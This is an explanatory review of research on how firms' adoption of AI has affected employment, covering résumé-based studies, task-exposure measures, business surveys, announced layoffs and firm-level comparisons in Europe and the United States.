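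The changes in seniority look small, but the average firm's junior share rose by only 0.18 points over the whole period. The AI specialists are too few to explain the rise in graduates and technical staff, and leaving them out makes little difference. Faster growth does not explain the changes either, because they remain after controlling for sales growth. The university instrument gives similar results for seniority and education, but its estimates for technical degrees are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

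"Junior" here means everyone who does not manage other people, including experienced specialists, or about 70 percent of all employees. Firms that invested in AI also asked for about half a year more education in their job adverts. The larger junior share is therefore not evidence that these firms were recruiting more beginners. Nor does it conflict with the fall in junior hiring after 2022, which *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026) presents as an early description rather than a causal estimate.

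The number of managers can also rise while their share falls. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, of whom 690 are junior, 200 are middle managers and 110 are senior managers. If its employment grows by 18 percent and the shares change as in the table, it ends up with about 830 junior employees, 225 middle managers and 120 senior managers. All three groups grow, but the junior group grows fastest.

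One explanation for the flatter structure comes from a theory of how firms organise knowledge. Junior employees pass difficult problems up to managers, who know more. If better data processing lets the juniors solve more of these problems themselves, each manager can supervise more people. For example, a loan officer with a reliable forecast of who will default needs to consult the branch manager less often. The résumés are consistent with this theory, but they do not show how these firms made decisions.

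The rise in graduates did not necessarily benefit graduates in general. The share of American employees with advanced degrees barely changed over the period, so Babina and colleagues infer that firms investing in AI drew educated workers away from other firms. Cognism's data do not include pay, so the researchers could not test whether the workers who moved earned more.

### Why exposed workplaces hired less

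The advert study and the résumé studies cover different kinds of AI adoption. The advert study isolated adoption driven by the tasks a workplace already did, where firms have the most to gain from using AI to replace labour. Babina and colleagues counted all investment in AI specialists, including those who worked on new products.

An insurer's claims office has high exposure to AI because its staff read forms all day, and the insurer may need fewer of them once it uses AI to read the forms. A tractor maker's factory has low exposure because AI cannot weld or assemble tractors, but the firm may hire more welders if it adds AI cameras to its tractors and they sell well. The advert study mainly captures cases like the claims office. The résumé study includes both kinds of firm and, according to its results, growth like the tractor maker's outweighed any losses like the insurer's.

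The advert study's same-firm estimates leave out any growth that AI brings to the firm as a whole, while Babina and colleagues include it because they compared whole firms. This cannot fully explain why the results differ, because the advert study also found less hiring at exposed workplaces when it compared different firms.

The simple correlations in the two studies agree, since workplaces that advertised for more AI staff were also recruiting more staff of other kinds. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues attribute this to selection. The timing and the university instrument in the résumé study are evidence that AI also caused some of the expansion, though neither shows how much.

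### Finding out what each firm uses AI for

Neither approach can show which of a firm's employees the AI affects. A count of specialists does not show what they are working on, and an exposure index gives accountants the same score at every firm. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the affected employees from what the specialists wrote about their work. They used about 58 million LinkedIn profiles of people at American public firms, mainly from 2014 to 2023.

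One JPMorgan employee, for example, described managing models that forecast risk and fraud in car, card and home loans. A language model shortened this to the AI's use, forecasting risk and fraud in lending. The researchers collected more than a million such uses from about 500,000 jobs.

They then compared each use with about 20,000 tasks in the O\*NET database by converting every text into a list of numbers, in which texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The task closest to the JPMorgan example was preparing reports on the risk of lending money, which is part of a credit analyst's job. They treated a use as relevant to a task if the pair was among the 5 percent most similar of all pairs. A task's exposure at a firm is the share of the firm's AI uses that are relevant to it.

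The same occupation can therefore have different exposure to AI at different employers. JPMorgan used AI for tasks similar to those of accountants and financial specialists, while Walmart used it for pricing and supplies, which resembled the work of buyers and purchasing managers. Researchers can use these differences to compare accountants at one firm with accountants at another, so an economy-wide decline in accounting does not distort the result.

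Similar wording does not show whether AI replaces people in a task or helps them with it. Hampole and colleagues therefore checked whether firms later asked for the related skills less often in their job adverts. Even between two tasks in the same occupation at the same firm, one standard deviation more exposure to AI lowered demand for the related skills by about 2 percent over five years. This suggests that AI replaced some human work, but the effect is small. In the first version of the paper, their estimate was 4.5 percent.

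### Average exposure and concentration

Suppose AI takes over some of the tasks in a job. Whether the firm then wants fewer people in that job depends partly on what they can do with the time they save. In the model of Hampole and colleagues, two statistics describe how AI affects an occupation within a firm:

- **Average exposure** is the mean exposure of the occupation's tasks, with more weight on the tasks that matter most to the job.
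- **Concentration** is the variance of exposure across those tasks. It is zero if AI affects all tasks equally and high if AI affects a few tasks strongly and the rest hardly at all.

The model predicts that higher average exposure to AI lowers demand for an occupation, as long as replacing people with AI within a task is easier than shifting work between occupations. The condition matters because AI also makes the occupation's work cheaper, which encourages the firm to use more of it. For the same average exposure, demand is higher when the exposure is more concentrated.

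The following example has two jobs, each with five equally important tasks. For simplicity, exposure here is the share of a task that AI can do.

| | Exposure of the five tasks | Average exposure | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office administrator | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Customer service agent | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.20 | 0 |

The administrator's employer buys software that handles expense reports from start to finish. The administrator spends the freed time on the other four tasks, such as dealing with suppliers and organising events. The software can't do any of these, and the firm gets more out of them because the administrator has more time for them.

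The agent's employer buys a chatbot that answers a fifth of enquiries of every type. The agent saves just as much time but has no unaffected task to move to. The simplest response is to employ four agents instead of five. An exposure index based only on the average would give both jobs the same score.

Concentration makes a loss smaller, but it does not guarantee that the administrator's job is safe. In the model, demand rises only if the technology improves a great deal and in few tasks. In the data, sales managers and telemarketers had similar average exposure to AI that automates dealings with customers, but the exposure was more concentrated for sales managers, so the model predicts smaller losses for them.

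### How the effects offset each other

Hampole and colleagues also used an instrument based on the universities where firms recruit. State Street and BNY Mellon are similar banks, but State Street mostly recruited in Massachusetts, and BNY Mellon in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. If more graduates of the Massachusetts universities move into AI jobs, State Street can hire AI staff more easily. The researchers predicted which tasks a firm would use AI for by looking at what all other firms were using it for.

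The table shows the estimated change in an occupation's employment over five years when a factor is one standard deviation higher. The first two rows compare occupations within a firm, and the third compares firms in the same industry.

| | Simple regression | With instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposure | −8.0% | −14.6% |
| Concentration | +1.9% | +7.5% |
| Firm's overall use of AI | +10.3% | +19.7% |

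All three effects have the direction the model predicts. The loss from average exposure is well supported, and it remains at about 10 percent after controlling for nationwide changes in each occupation. The size of the gain from concentration is less certain, because the estimate using instruments is four times as large as the one from a simple regression. Hampole and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in measuring concentration at firms with few recorded AI uses, which would make the simple estimate too small. That is plausible, but if the simple estimate is closer to the truth, moving to other tasks makes up for only a small part of the loss.

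Applying the estimates to actual jobs shows how far the effects cancel out. These figures give the effect on employment over five years relative to the average job:

| Occupation group | Average exposure | Concentration | Employer's use of AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and financial | −9.8% | +5.9% | +1.7% | −2.2% |
| Architecture and engineering | −6.6% | +2.5% | +2.8% | −1.3% |
| Management | −2.1% | +1.4% | +0.9% | +0.2% |
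| Office and administrative | +3.1% | −2.5% | +0.4% | +1.0% |
| Legal | +10.9% | −6.3% | +2.9% | +7.6% |
| Food preparation and serving | +13.3% | −6.4% | −11.4% | −4.6% |

Business and financial staff lose the most from average exposure, but over three-quarters of that loss is offset because the exposure is concentrated and their employers grow. Cooks' and waiters' tasks are barely exposed to AI, which helps them relative to other workers, but restaurants rarely adopt AI and so grow more slowly than firms that do. Lawyers did well because machine learning in this period was of little use for legal tasks, which may not be true of generative AI.

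The same pattern appears across pay levels. The best-paid jobs were among the most exposed, and exposure alone would have cut their share of employment by about 7 percent. With the two offsetting effects included, their share rose by about 3 percent. For the middle 60 percent of the pay scale, the total effect was close to zero. These offsetting effects help explain why the advert study found less hiring at exposed workplaces but no clear change in national employment by occupation.

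These figures are all relative, and the gains and losses add up to zero by construction, so they cannot show whether AI raised or lowered total employment.

### Agreement and disagreement between the studies

Both teams found that firms with more AI staff hired more people. Using the instrument, Hampole and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use raised a firm's employment by 6.8 percent and its sales by 9.7 percent over five years. The estimates shrank only slightly when the researchers excluded the 50 universities that produced the most AI workers, the 50 firms that employed the most of them, and the technology industries. This makes it less likely that famous universities or technology companies explain the result.

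The agreement is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because both teams studied public firms, used online résumés and relied on closely related instruments. The first version of Hampole and colleagues' paper provides a partial check, because it based its instrument on the AI staff at other companies from which a firm tended to recruit, instead of on the firm's links to universities. The estimates for average exposure and concentration were almost the same, at about −14 and +8 percent.

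Babina and colleagues found no productivity gain, while Hampole and colleagues found that total factor productivity rose by about 7.5 percent. Hampole and colleagues' data run five years later, to 2023, so the results may differ because firms needed time to learn how to use AI efficiently. The difference matters for workers because if AI only adds new products, employment grows in step with sales, but if it also raises productivity, firms need fewer people for each dollar of sales.

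### What résumés miss

A firm that buys its AI from a supplier may employ nobody who lists AI on a résumé, and both methods then count it as a non-adopter. Hampole and colleagues cite survey data in which only 49 percent of firms that use AI intensively do their own AI research and development, but those that do employ 77 percent of the group's workers. Both methods therefore work better for large employers than for small ones.

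If bought-in AI has the same effects as AI built in-house, counting firms that buy AI as non-adopters makes the estimates too small. But the effects may differ, because a firm that builds its own AI may be developing a new product, while one that buys a chatbot for its call centre may mainly want to save labour. In that case, résumé data would capture more of the AI that creates jobs than of the AI that replaces them.

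Babina and colleagues checked for this problem by searching résumés for mentions of about a hundred outside AI products, such as IBM's Watson. Including these mentions in their measure barely changed the results, but the check works only if employees list the products they use. Acharya, Shao and Xu, in *AI and Productivity*, used the dates when firms installed AI products instead of résumés. They found that after adopting AI, firms patented more than firms that had not adopted it. This supports the link between AI and innovation, but it doesn't show how AI affects jobs.

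Résumés are even less suited to tracking chatbots. An accountant who uses ChatGPT to draft emails is unlikely to list this as AI work, and the firm does not need a specialist for it. Babina and colleagues' data end in 2018, before such tools existed, and Hampole and colleagues' data end in 2023, when the tools had only just begun to spread. The model of average exposure and concentration may still apply to generative AI, but the estimates for particular occupations probably do not, because generative AI can do different tasks than earlier AI.

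Both teams also combined individual careers into totals for firms or occupations. When the share of middle managers falls, these totals cannot show whether managers lost their jobs, fewer people were promoted, or the firm hired more people below them.

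## What firms say they have done with their workforces

Unlike résumés, surveys can cover firms that buy their AI as well as those that build it, and managers can report what AI has changed. Most say it has not affected how many people they employ. Job cuts are more common among firms that use AI in many parts of the business or have systems built for them, and large firms expect to make more cuts than they have so far.

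### The earlier picture

In its 2019 Annual Business Survey, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI, robots, specialised software and two other technologies. In *Automation and the Workforce* (2022), Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues analysed answers from more than 300,000 firms. Only a few percent of firms used AI, but they employed about one in eight American workers because large firms were the most likely to use it.

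One of the reasons firms gave for adopting these technologies was to automate tasks their employees had been doing. Adopters tended to report that they now needed more skilled workers. They reported small effects on the number of workers, with no clear overall increase or decrease.

After the release of ChatGPT, the Bureau added questions about AI to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which collects new answers every two weeks. *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, found that about 27 percent of firms using AI had replaced some worker tasks with it. Only about 5 percent reported that AI had changed how many people they employed. Firms expected these shares to rise to nearly 35 and 12 percent in the near future.

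### How American firms use AI now

The Bureau began asking a second, longer set of AI questions in November 2025. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers up to January 2026 in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* and found that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or finance. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32 percent.

Adoption had since risen to 19.8 percent in early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and *Fortune* reported in December that it had reached about a quarter. The growth up to May came from firms with at least 20 employees.

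Of the firms using AI, 57 percent had it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Bureau listed. The most common were sales and marketing (52 percent of firms using AI), strategy and business development (45 percent) and information technology (41 percent). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common.

The Bureau also asked whether workers used AI for their own tasks. They did at 23 percent of firms, compared with the 18 percent of firms that used AI in a business function. For instance, an estate agent might write listings with ChatGPT although the agency has no AI of its own. Some firms use AI when their workers don't, such as a shop whose software sets prices automatically. Where workers used generative AI, they used it mostly for writing or editing (85 percent of firms), searching for information or technical help (50 percent) and analysing documents (47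 percent).

In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* (Jarmin 2026), two-thirds of firms using AI said that it only helped people with work they still did. About one in four had used it to replace worker tasks, and 71 percent of those had replaced only a small number. By these figures, roughly 7 percent of firms using AI have replaced more than a small number of tasks. Only 2 percent of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment.

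Augmentation can still reduce hiring. If AI helps ten paralegals do the work of eleven, a law firm may never recruit the eleventh, yet its manager could truthfully answer that AI only helps the staff and that employment has not fallen. The response rate was also low. About 117,000 businesses answered, around 10 percent of those the Bureau contacted, and the others may use AI differently.

### Deeper use goes with job cuts

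The overall figure of 2 percent covers both light and heavy users of AI. Bonney and colleagues used regressions to test which kinds of AI use were associated with reported job cuts. Firms were more likely to report cuts if they used AI in more functions or had invested more in operational changes around it, such as training staff, adjusting workflows or buying new technology. The range of tasks for which workers used AI had no significant association with cuts once the regression accounted for the other two factors.

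An invented example shows how cuts can be rare overall but common among heavy users. Of 1,000 firms, 900 use AI lightly, and 9 of those have cut jobs because of it. The other 100 use AI throughout the business, and 11 of those have cut jobs because of it. The rate is 2 percent overall, 1 percent among light users and 11 percent among heavy users. If heavy use causes the cuts, the overall rate will rise as more firms use AI heavily.

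The survey cannot show whether AI causes firms to shrink, because a firm that already plans to shrink may invest in AI as part of that plan. Jarmin warns that it is difficult to attribute effects to AI from such data. However, firms that use AI more broadly report better commercial performance, which makes it less likely that they are simply in trouble.

### What executives report and what they expect

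The Census figures show how many firms cut jobs but not the size of the cuts. Surveys of executives give some idea of that. Between November 2025 and January 2026, researchers at three central banks and an Australian university put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 percent of their firms used AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

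Yotzov and colleagues found that about 90 percent of firms reported no effect of AI on their employment over the previous three years (NBER, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, 2026). Only about 60 percent expected no effect over the next three.

On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over those three years, and to lower employment by 0.7 percent. These forecasts are roughly consistent, because a firm needs about 0.6 percent fewer workers if each produces 1.4 percent more but total output rises only 0.8 percent. In a separate survey, employees instead expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

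Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 financial executives at American firms around the end of 2025. They asked the executives how AI had changed employment in 2025 and how they expected it to change employment in 2026. Large firms here are those with at least 500 employees.

| Average change in employment due to AI | Reported for 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
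|---|---|---|
| Large firms | −0.01% | −0.70% |
| Small firms | −0.01% | +0.08% |

Almost none of the effect had happened yet when the executives answered. The averages are also approximate, because executives chose from ranges such as a decrease of 1 to 5 percent, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. An average of −0.7 percent could mean that about three-quarters of large firms expected no change and the rest expected cuts of around 3 percent.

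Weighted to represent the whole economy, the forecasts imply about 502,000 fewer jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4 percent of American employment. The margin of error runs from 262,000 to 741,000 jobs. High-skill services account for about 271,000 of the lost jobs and finance for about 111,000. The expected declines in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services are too small to distinguish from zero.

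The forecasts have some credibility because executives in the main survey have predicted their own firms' sales, prices and wages fairly accurately, according to Baslandze and colleagues. Forecasts of AI's effect on employment are harder to check, because nobody can observe how many people a firm would have employed without AI.

The median large firm expected to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median small firm $357, mostly on subscriptions, services and training. Firms spending such modest sums are unlikely to have already replaced many workers with AI.

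Results from S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026) look more negative. In a worldwide survey of private firms, the share reporting that AI had cost jobs over the past 12 months was 5 percentage points larger than the share reporting that it had added jobs. Most firms could still have seen no effect, since the gap would also be 5 points if, for example, 10 percent reported losses, 5 percent reported gains and 85 percent reported no change. Firms expected the gap to shrink to 2 points over the next year, whereas executives in the other two surveys expected the effect on jobs to become more negative.

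### Which jobs executives expect to change

Half of the executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues said that AI would not replace any roles or responsibilities at their firm. Another 44 percent named some that it would replace, and the rest were unsure. The researchers sorted the answers by occupation and calculated an index:

negative exposure = firms that say AI will replace work in the occupation ÷ firms that say it will enhance that work

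A value of 2 means that twice as many firms expect AI to replace work in the occupation as expect it to enhance that work.

| Occupation group | Negative exposure |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 2.03 |
| Business and financial | 0.83 |
| Computer and information technology | 0.60 |
| Legal | 0.47 |
| Production | 0.31 |
| Sales | 0.30 |
| Management | 0.14 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.10 |

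Only office and administrative work scores above 1. The index somewhat overstates replacement, because a firm that mentioned an occupation under both headings counts only as replacing it. The index measures how many firms expect a change, so it doesn't show how many jobs they expect to cut.

Hampole and colleagues found that office and administrative jobs did slightly better than the average job with earlier AI. But executives now expect these jobs to do worse, perhaps because chatbots can draft letters and answer routine enquiries.

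Executives expected the share of employees in routine clerical roles to fall by more than 2 percentage points between 2025 and 2028, mostly at large firms. They expected a smaller rise in skilled technical roles, such as engineering and data analysis, mostly at small firms. If they are right, a clerk who loses a job at a large insurer might have to retrain and move to a smaller firm to get one of the new technical roles.

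### Chatbots and custom systems at small British firms

A survey of British firms helps explain why deeper use of AI goes with job cuts. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026) uses 672 responses that the British Chambers of Commerce collected in early 2026, mostly from firms with up to 250 employees. Over half of the firms used AI. Of these, 298 had only generic tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, while 65 had a bespoke system. A bespoke system is one tailored to a firm's own operations, such as cameras that check a factory's products for defects.

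About a fifth of firms with bespoke systems said AI had slightly reduced their staff over the past 12 months, compared with 3 percent of firms with only generic tools. The difference remains after controlling for sector, region, size and several other characteristics. But only 65 firms had bespoke systems, and about 13 of them reported a reduction, so the exact share is uncertain.

Firms with bespoke systems also had about three times the odds of having restructured job roles, and firms that had restructured were much more likely to have cut staff. This makes sense because a firm can buy a chatbot subscription without changing who does what, but if a system handles orders from start to finish, managers have to decide what the order clerks will do instead. But as in the American data, some firms may have commissioned a bespoke system because they already intended to cut jobs.

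Firms that had restructured were also more likely than others to report a growing need for staff who understood AI and for staff with communication and interpersonal skills. They were no more likely to report a growing need for technical or analytical skills.

Among firms using AI, 14 percent of those that planned to invest in AI training expected to reduce their headcount because of AI, compared with 4 percent of those with no training plans. Some employers apparently intend to cut jobs and train the workers who remain.

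The heaviest users were an exception. About 3.5 percent of firms using AI, roughly a dozen, said that AI did at least as many of their tasks as people did. None had cut staff, and they tended to be small and to expect growth. Bharier and colleagues suggest that these firms built their operations around AI from the start, in which case they had few existing jobs to cut.

Managers at British firms, like the executives in the larger surveys, were less certain about the future than about the past. More than 90 percent of AI users said that AI had not affected staffing over the past year, but only 77 percent expected no effect over the next year. The rest expected cuts, expected growth or did not know.

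### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Company announcements give a different impression. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce each month and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 20,992 of these to AI, according to a Chinese news report on the same data (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). In May, they attributed 38,579 cuts to AI (CME Group, 2026).

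| 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | about 1,300 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Job cuts attributed to AI were 160 percent higher in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, while total announced cuts fell by 41 percent. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, says in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were citing AI for cuts in November.

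The share of announced job cuts attributed to AI fell from 40 percent in May to 3 percent in October, then rose to 28 percent in November. AI's capabilities did not change that much within weeks, so the swings probably reflect a few large announcements. This is one reason the layoff count and the surveys can differ. A company that announces 10,000 cuts adds 10,000 to Challenger's count but is only one of the 117,000 firms in the Census survey.

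The timing also differs, because an announced cut can be counted years before the jobs disappear. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it planned to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. A company with such a plan could honestly say today that AI had not reduced its employment.

Announcements of job cuts also leave out the workers a firm hires. A bank that dismisses 500 clerks and hires 500 engineers would announce 500 job cuts, although its total employment would not change.

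Challenger's count records the reasons employers give, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that nobody has checked these independently. Kolko's point that AI can be a less embarrassing explanation than over-hiring applies more to public announcements than to survey answers, which investors do not see. A company may also cut staff to pay for its investment in AI, even though AI is not doing the work of the people who lost their jobs. A company's claim that it cut jobs because of AI is more credible when it names the work that AI will take over.

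The two kinds of evidence disagree less about the size of the effect than it may seem. The 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI, about 0.1 percent of American employment, are well below the 502,000 that executives expected AI to remove in 2026. Part of the gap may come from firms that shrink by not replacing people who leave, which lowers employment in payroll records but never appears in layoff announcements.

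## Employment before and after adoption: European firms and American spending records

A manager who says that AI has not changed employment is guessing how many people the firm would have employed without it. Economists can check this by using records to compare changes in employment at firms that adopted AI and at similar firms that did not. Recent comparisons in Europe and the United States found no general fall in employment at adopting firms. Adopters across the European Union produced more per worker with the same number of staff, French adopters grew by about 5 percent, and American firms that spent heavily on AI grew by about 10 percent.

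The American figure is the hardest to interpret because growing firms tend to buy more of everything, including AI. Headcount also leaves out freelancers, and American spending records suggest that some firms have replaced freelancers with AI.

### Predicting European adoption from American firms

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Bank for International Settlements, January 2026), combined company accounts with an annual survey by the European Investment Bank. The survey covers about 12,000 firms in the EU and 800 in the United States, none of them in finance.

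The survey asks whether a firm uses "big data analytics and AI", so a retailer that runs ordinary statistics on millions of sales may count as an adopter. By this definition, 40 percent of the American firms were adopters in 2025, according to *Europe’s position in the global AI landscape* (Revoltella, Weiss and Wolski, 2026). That is more than twice the 18 percent that the Census Bureau found at the end of the year.

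Well-run firms are more likely to adopt AI and would be more productive without it. To deal with this selection, the researchers used the behaviour of American firms as an instrument. They took the idea from a 1998 study by the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, who used the characteristics of industries in one country to study growth in others. The method has four steps:

1. For each European firm, find American firms of similar size in the same sector, with similar investment, innovation, financing and management practices.
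2. Calculate what share of these American firms use AI.
3. Use that share to predict whether the European firm uses AI.
4. Compare European firms with high and low predicted adoption, and scale the difference in their results by the difference in their actual adoption.

An invented example shows how the last step works. Suppose 50 percent of the American counterparts of one group of European firms use AI, compared with 20 percent of the counterparts of a second group. Among the European firms, 45 percent of the first group and 35 percent of the second use AI, and output per worker is 0.4 percent higher in the first group. If AI explains the whole gap in output per worker, then 10 percentage points more adoption raised it by 0.4 percent, and going from no firms using AI to all of them would raise it by 4 percent.

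The method works only if American adoption predicts European adoption. This is likely, since a technology that suits a mid-sized machinery maker in Ohio probably also suits one in Bavaria. American adoption must also be related to the European firm's results only through that firm's own use of AI. In a column quoted in Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, the researchers argue that this second condition holds because American firms operate under different institutions, regulations and policies.

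That argument covers conditions specific to Europe, but not the characteristics used for matching. Two European firms of the same size in the same sector have different American counterparts only because they differ in investment, innovation, financing or management. Any of these differences could affect productivity even without AI. If better management alone made the first group in the example 0.2 percent more productive, the true effect of AI would be 2 percent instead of 4.

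The researchers control for country, sector, year and several financial characteristics. They also check that the European firms and their American counterparts are nearly identical in observed characteristics. This check supports the matching, but it can't show whether innovation or management affects productivity directly.

Other studies of AI adoption use different instruments, each with its own weakness:

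| Study | What predicts adoption | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues | The tasks a workplace's staff did in 2010–12 | Workplaces with these tasks may have cut hiring for other reasons |
| Babina and colleagues | Links to universities with many AI researchers | These firms may have had better engineers in general |
| Raymond and Dillon | The date of a firm's contract review with GitHub | Firms may buy other software at the same review |
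| Aldasoro and colleagues | AI use among similar American firms | What makes firms similar may also make them productive |

The contract dates are the most convincing of these because firms fixed them before the product existed. But they apply only to one coding assistant at large companies, while the American counterparts let researchers study thousands of firms in every sector outside finance.

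### More output with the same staff

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4 percent on average and did not reduce employment in the short run. If employment stayed the same, the adopters' total output also rose by about 4 percent.

They attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning that each worker had more equipment, software and other capital to work with. A firm has to pay for that capital, so 4 percent more output did not give it 4 percent more to share between its owners and workers.

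Three of the same researchers give a somewhat different account in their policy brief. Revoltella and colleagues found that firms using big data and AI also had higher total factor productivity, which measures output relative to both capital and labour. They credit these technologies with about 12 percent of its growth between 2019 and 2025. If capital deepening explained the whole gain in output per worker, total factor productivity would not have risen. The brief uses changes within each firm over time rather than the American instrument, which may explain the difference. The evidence that output per worker rose is therefore stronger than the evidence on why it rose.

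The employment result is good evidence against large job cuts but weaker evidence against small ones. Innovative and well-managed firms probably tend to expand regardless of AI, so if the instrument partly picks up good management, the estimated effect of AI on employment would be too favourable and could hide a small loss. The result agrees with what most executives say about their own firms and with *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which compared whole industries in Europe and the United States. Industries that adopted more AI had faster productivity growth, but adoption had no clear link with employment. Bick and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the faster growth.

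The gains went mainly to medium-sized and large firms. Large firms were also more likely to use AI. Among firms with more than 250 employees, 45 percent used it, compared with 24 percent of those with 10 to 49. According to *Economically significant*, heise's German news report on the study, small firms often lack the money and expertise to use AI on the necessary scale.

Firms that also spent on training and software gained more from AI. According to Slashdot, one additional percentage point of spending on training increased AI's effect on productivity by 5.9 percent, and the same increase in spending on software and data raised it by 2.4 percent. If these are percentages of the original effect, one more point of spending on training would raise a gain of 4 percent to about 4.2 percent. Firms that train their staff may also be better managed, so training may not explain the whole difference.

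Adopters paid higher average wages too, but this may reflect whom they recruited rather than raises for existing staff.

### What French firms used AI for

An average effect of zero on employment can hide gains from some uses of AI and losses from others. Researchers can study these separately in France because the national survey of firms' technology asks what they use AI for. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, linked the survey responses to employment records. They compared employment from 2014 to 2022 at 232 firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 with employment at 636 firms that did not.

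Most adopters bought ready-made software, so the study includes many firms that a count of AI specialists would miss. Adopters had 108 employees on average, compared with 35 at other firms, and engineers made up 18 percent of their staff, compared with 6 percent at other firms.

The researchers used difference-in-differences. In simplified form, their model is:

log employment = firm's usual level + industry's change that year + effect of adoption that year + error

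The industry term removes booms and slumps that affect a whole industry.

Employment at adopters rose by about 5 percent relative to other firms, and so did sales. Aghion and colleagues suggest that AI made firms more productive, and that the resulting growth more than offset any displacement of workers. But sales per worker barely changed. Firms may have become more productive and passed the savings on in lower prices, or they may have grown for another reason.

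The researchers divided occupations into three groups. Some are highly exposed to AI and consist mostly of tasks it might do without people. Others, such as architects and graphic designers, are highly exposed but have many tasks that AI is unlikely to take over. The third group, which includes cooks and roofers, has little exposure. Employment grew even in the group that AI seemed most likely to replace, but the results depended on how the firm used AI:

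| Occupations | Overall change in employment | Uses of AI linked to growth | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly exposed, easier to replace | Growth | Production processes, computer security | Administration: slight fall |
| Highly exposed, harder to replace | Slight growth | Production processes, personnel management | Logistics: no change |
| Little exposed | No change | Production processes | Marketing and sales: fall |

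When a furniture factory uses AI to read invoices, the AI does part of the invoice clerk's job. But if the factory uses AI to detect faults in its furniture, it may sell more and have more invoices for the clerk to process.

The results for each use are less reliable than the overall result. Three groups of occupations and seven uses make 21 combinations, with only 232 adopters in total, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Aghion and colleagues also found that each group's share of employment stayed about the same after adoption, which suggests that adopters expanded without changing the mix of jobs much.

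The overall result has a weakness too, because demand for adopters' products may have risen at about the time they adopted AI, as Aghion and colleagues acknowledge. The pandemic is one possible cause. The industry controls use broad categories that may group online shops with high-street shops. If online shops were more likely to have bought AI, their growth during the lockdowns would look like an effect of AI. The study also covers only AI from before the spread of chatbots.

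### American firms that pay for generative AI

Payment records show when each firm started buying generative AI and how much it spent. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matches payments by 21,559 American firms with their monthly headcounts from January 2021 to February 2026. The payments come from Ramp, which sells company cards and spending-management software, and the headcounts from Revelio Labs, which compiles them from online career profiles.

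All three authors work for one of these companies. Ramp has a commercial interest in firms' spending, and its customers are not typical American firms. The authors expect their sample to lean towards firms keen on technology.

A firm counts as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. This excludes firms where a single employee tried out a tool for a few weeks. Adopters are ranked by their average monthly AI spending over those three months per employee, using headcount just before adoption. The top third are heavy spenders and the rest are light spenders.

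| | Never adopted | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average headcount | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Median growth in headcount over the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |

Heavy spending here is about $400 per employee a year, not much more than the $357 that the median small firm in the survey of American financial executives expected to spend in 2026. The $100 minimum also makes small firms more likely to count as heavy spenders, because a firm with ten employees has to spend at least $10 per person to qualify as an adopter, while one with a thousand needs only 10 cents.

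After adoption, headcount at heavy spenders was 10.2 percent higher than at comparable firms (margin of error about 5 to 15 percent), and entry-level headcount was 12 percent higher. Light spenders showed no clear change in either, with an estimated difference in total headcount of −0.6 percent (margin of error about −4 to +3 percent).

The 10.2 percent is an average over the first 24 months. The gap between heavy spenders and comparable firms grew throughout that period:

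| Months after adoption | Difference in headcount at heavy spenders |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2% |
| 6 | 7% |
| 12 | 21% |
| 18 | 32% |
| 24 | 57% |

The average is much closer to the early figures because Kharazian and colleagues could observe only the earliest adopters for a full two years. This also makes the month 24 figure the least certain. They suggest that firms need time to learn where AI is useful and to build it into their work.

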